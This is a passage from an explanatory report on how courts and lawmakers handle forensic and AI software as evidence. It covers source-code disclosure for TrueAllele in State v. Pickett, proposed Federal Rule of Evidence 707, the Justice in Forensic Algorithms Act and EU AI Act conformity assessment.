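A reviewer found it odd that the code gives the last reading half the weight, but the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted this because the last air to leave the lungs reflects blood alcohol most accurately. Code review fairly often finds odd code that turns out to be defensible, which is one reason a court needs to hear from the developer as well as the reviewer.

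### Trade secrets and *State v. Pickett*

Developers usually resist disclosure by claiming their source code is a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A DNA program can take years to write, and a leak could let a rival reuse its methods cheaply. Developers also argue that defendants lose little, because validation studies and a working copy let them test the program's answers. The commercial worry is genuine, but it is much weaker for a public body such as New York City's laboratory, which made the same claim for FST.

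Many developers offer a compromise, such as the working copy that STRmix's developers lend to defence experts. Cybergenetics offered stricter terms in *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case that relied on its program TrueAllele. According to the appeals court's opinion, the defence expert could read the code on a supervised machine and take handwritten notes, but would have to accept $1 million in liability if the material was mishandled. The company estimated that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

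That estimate was meant to show that review is impractical, but it is hard to reconcile with an offer of handwritten notes. Reviewers also don't need to read everything. To look for differences between the published method and the program, they can start with the parts that calculate the likelihood ratio.

In 2021 the appeals court ordered prosecutors to give the defence the source code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. The court wanted to know whether the code "functions as the science underpinning probabilistic genotyping necessitates". It also considered acceptance among computer scientists separately from acceptance among forensic scientists, as Schwartz wants courts to do. Later that year *Ellis* became the first federal case in which a court ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, according to *Litigating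 DNA Software Panel* (Matthews, 2022). The *Declaration of Dr. Mats Heimdahl and Dr. Jeanna Matthews* (2020), written for the defence, had called the program "a black box" that Perlin did not want anyone to open.

The two courts decided only that the defence should be able to examine TrueAllele. Neither found that it gives wrong answers. Schwartz regards *Pickett* as an anomaly so far, and *Burrus* came two years after it.

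A protective order addresses most of the commercial concerns about disclosing code, but it can also keep a reviewer's findings secret, as the order covering FST's code did for more than a year. A better order would keep the code confidential but let the reviewer report faults that could affect other people.

Schwartz proposes a simpler solution, in which the rules of admissibility would require disclosure and a judge would not have to weigh the trade secret at all. A company could keep its code private and stay out of criminal trials, or disclose it and sell to crime laboratories. If it kept the code private, prosecutors could lose sound evidence, and so could defendants, since programs such as TrueAllele sometimes produce results that favour them.

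### What public defenders run into

A right to inspect software is of little use to a lawyer who lacks the time or an expert to do it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in US public defence, including lawyers and the technical staff who work with them, about efforts to challenge face recognition, gunshot detection, DNA software and similar tools.

The participants described three groups of obstacles. Developers and police disclosed too little about how they built, tested and used the tools. Judges and jurors tended to accept software output uncritically. Experts were hard to find, because few people have the right knowledge, are available, and will work for the defence at the rates it can pay.

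Several participants described a frustrating pattern in which a judge would let the defence examine a tool closely, and the prosecutor or the company would then withdraw the evidence. The defendant benefits, but nobody tests the tool, and the next defendant has to start again. Withdrawal doesn't prove that the tool was bad, because a prosecutor with other evidence may just want to avoid months of delay, and a company may think one case isn't worth the risk of a leak. Even so, outsiders may learn least about the tools whose owners are most reluctant to allow testing.

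Public defenders' workloads make all of this harder. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost 75 percent of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 150 felonies or 400 misdemeanours per lawyer per year. A lawyer who works 2,000 hours a year and takes 150 felony cases has about 13 hours for each. Those hours have to cover witnesses, the client, hearings and any plea negotiations, as well as the software.

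Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how often these obstacles occur, but they are better evidence of what kinds exist. Everyone interviewed worked on one side, and prosecutors and vendors would presumably describe some of the same episodes differently.

Admissibility rules don't apply to face recognition matches that prosecutors never offer as evidence. Many police departments treat a match as an investigative lead, not as grounds for an arrest. The match may lead detectives to a suspect, and prosecutors may then rely on a witness's identification at trial instead. In that case, the judge has no occasion to ask who tested the software.

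### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

In federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The testimony has to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. It is less clear what happens when a party offers a program's output without an expert, perhaps through a technician who pressed the button and has no idea how the system works. The judges and lawyers who draft changes to the evidence rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. (One of them is Valerie Caproni, the judge who ordered New York to hand over FST's code.)

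The 2025 draft, as quoted by Law360, would admit "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if the evidence met Rule 702's requirements, and would exempt "basic scientific instruments". The drafters published a version for comment in August 2025. By the February 2026 deadline, they had received 59 written comments, according to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

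Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which urged the committee to reject the rule, pointed out that the term, read literally, would cover a computer printout. Others thought the exemption for instruments was vague. The Alcotest is a reason to be wary of any such exemption, because a device that seems simple from the outside can run faulty software.

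LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules already deal with sophisticated computer analysis. Some commenters wanted to wait for real problems to appear before adopting it. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already offer AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

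One objection was that by setting conditions for admitting AI output without an expert, the rule might encourage parties not to call one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, the rule would add conditions to a practice that is already allowed, though it could still make more lawyers aware of that option.

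At its May 2026 meeting, the committee favoured a redraft that responds to many of these points. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of machines in general, drops the exemption for instruments, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that found a low error rate, only "in exceptional circumstances".

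The redraft's explanatory note goes further than most US courts have. It would have judges consider:

- whether the training data represents the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether entities independent of the developer have evaluated it
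- whether those evaluators and the opposing party can get access, for example through research licences
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

This comes close to what independent testers have been asking for, including a test that fits the case. But these are only factors to consider, so evidence from a system that does badly on one could still be admitted. The note defines "independent" only as separate from the developer. A crime laboratory that bought the program would presumably count as independent, as it would for IEEE but not for Matthews and her co-authors.

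The rule would also not cover most disputes over DNA software, because prosecutors normally present a STRmix or TrueAllele result through an analyst who testifies as an expert. Rule 702 already applies to that testimony, so Rule 707 would not. It would not have changed the outcome of *Lewis*. The redraft could still have an indirect effect if judges used its list of questions when applying Rule 702, which they are already free to do.

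The committee decided in May not to send the redraft out for comment yet. It planned instead to question technology experts and lawyers at its autumn meeting (15 October, according to LexVisio), partly to find out whether a rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. No version is in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that none could take effect for more than three years.

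### The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act

Congress could settle several of these disputes by statute. Representative Mark Takano introduced versions of the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law. The 2021 bill covers "software that relies on an automated or semiautomated computational process" to process, analyse or interpret evidence, as Jin and Salehi quote it. That definition plainly includes DNA software, whether or not the software counts as artificial intelligence.

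The bill would require NIST to write testing standards for forensic software and run a programme to test products against them. The standards would cover matters such as the conditions under which the software works and whether it affects some demographic groups worse than others. Federal law enforcement agencies, and laboratories working for them, could use only software that had been tested under the programme, and they would also have to validate it themselves.

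NIST already does something similar for face recognition, but developers take part voluntarily and a poor score has no legal effect. Under the bill, a developer that did not take part would lose its federal customers. NIST would also have to run DNA programs routinely. It would need a large stock of DNA mixtures that developers had not seen and whose contributors were known, including faint samples and mixtures from relatives, and the money to keep replacing them.

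Under the bill, defendants would get a working copy of the program and its source code, and developers could not use trade secrets to withhold relevant evidence. This would settle in advance the question of access, which took an appeal to resolve in *Pickett*. Developers could reasonably object that the bill goes further than that ruling, which left judges to weigh the need for disclosure in each case.

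The bill is limited mainly to federal cases, while states prosecute most crime in the United States. A central test by NIST would be a benchmark evaluation, which might expose a fault like the one in EuroForMix but could not establish whether an analyst in San Diego had counted six contributors as five. The bill's requirement that laboratories do their own validation is meant to cover such errors, but its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the underlying standard.

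### Self-assessment and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. The assessment checks a system against the act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. High-risk uses include sorting job applicants, deciding who gets public benefits, and helping police judge the reliability of evidence.

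For most of the listed uses, such as hiring software, the provider carries out this assessment itself. The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may do so only if it has fully applied the relevant official European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved for the purpose. When the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes the notified body's place. AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside assessor.

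The exception for biometrics makes the content of the official standards important, because a provider that fully followed a standard as loose as ASB 018 could avoid outside assessment and still know little about how its system fails. The act might not cover conventional DNA software at all, because a program that applies a formula written by statisticians may not meet the act's definition of AI.

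The act entered into force in August 2024. Under its original timetable, the high-risk rules would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were not ready.

Providers can also decide in some cases that the high-risk rules don't apply to their system, for example because it does only a narrow procedural task. But a provider that decides this about a listed use must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.
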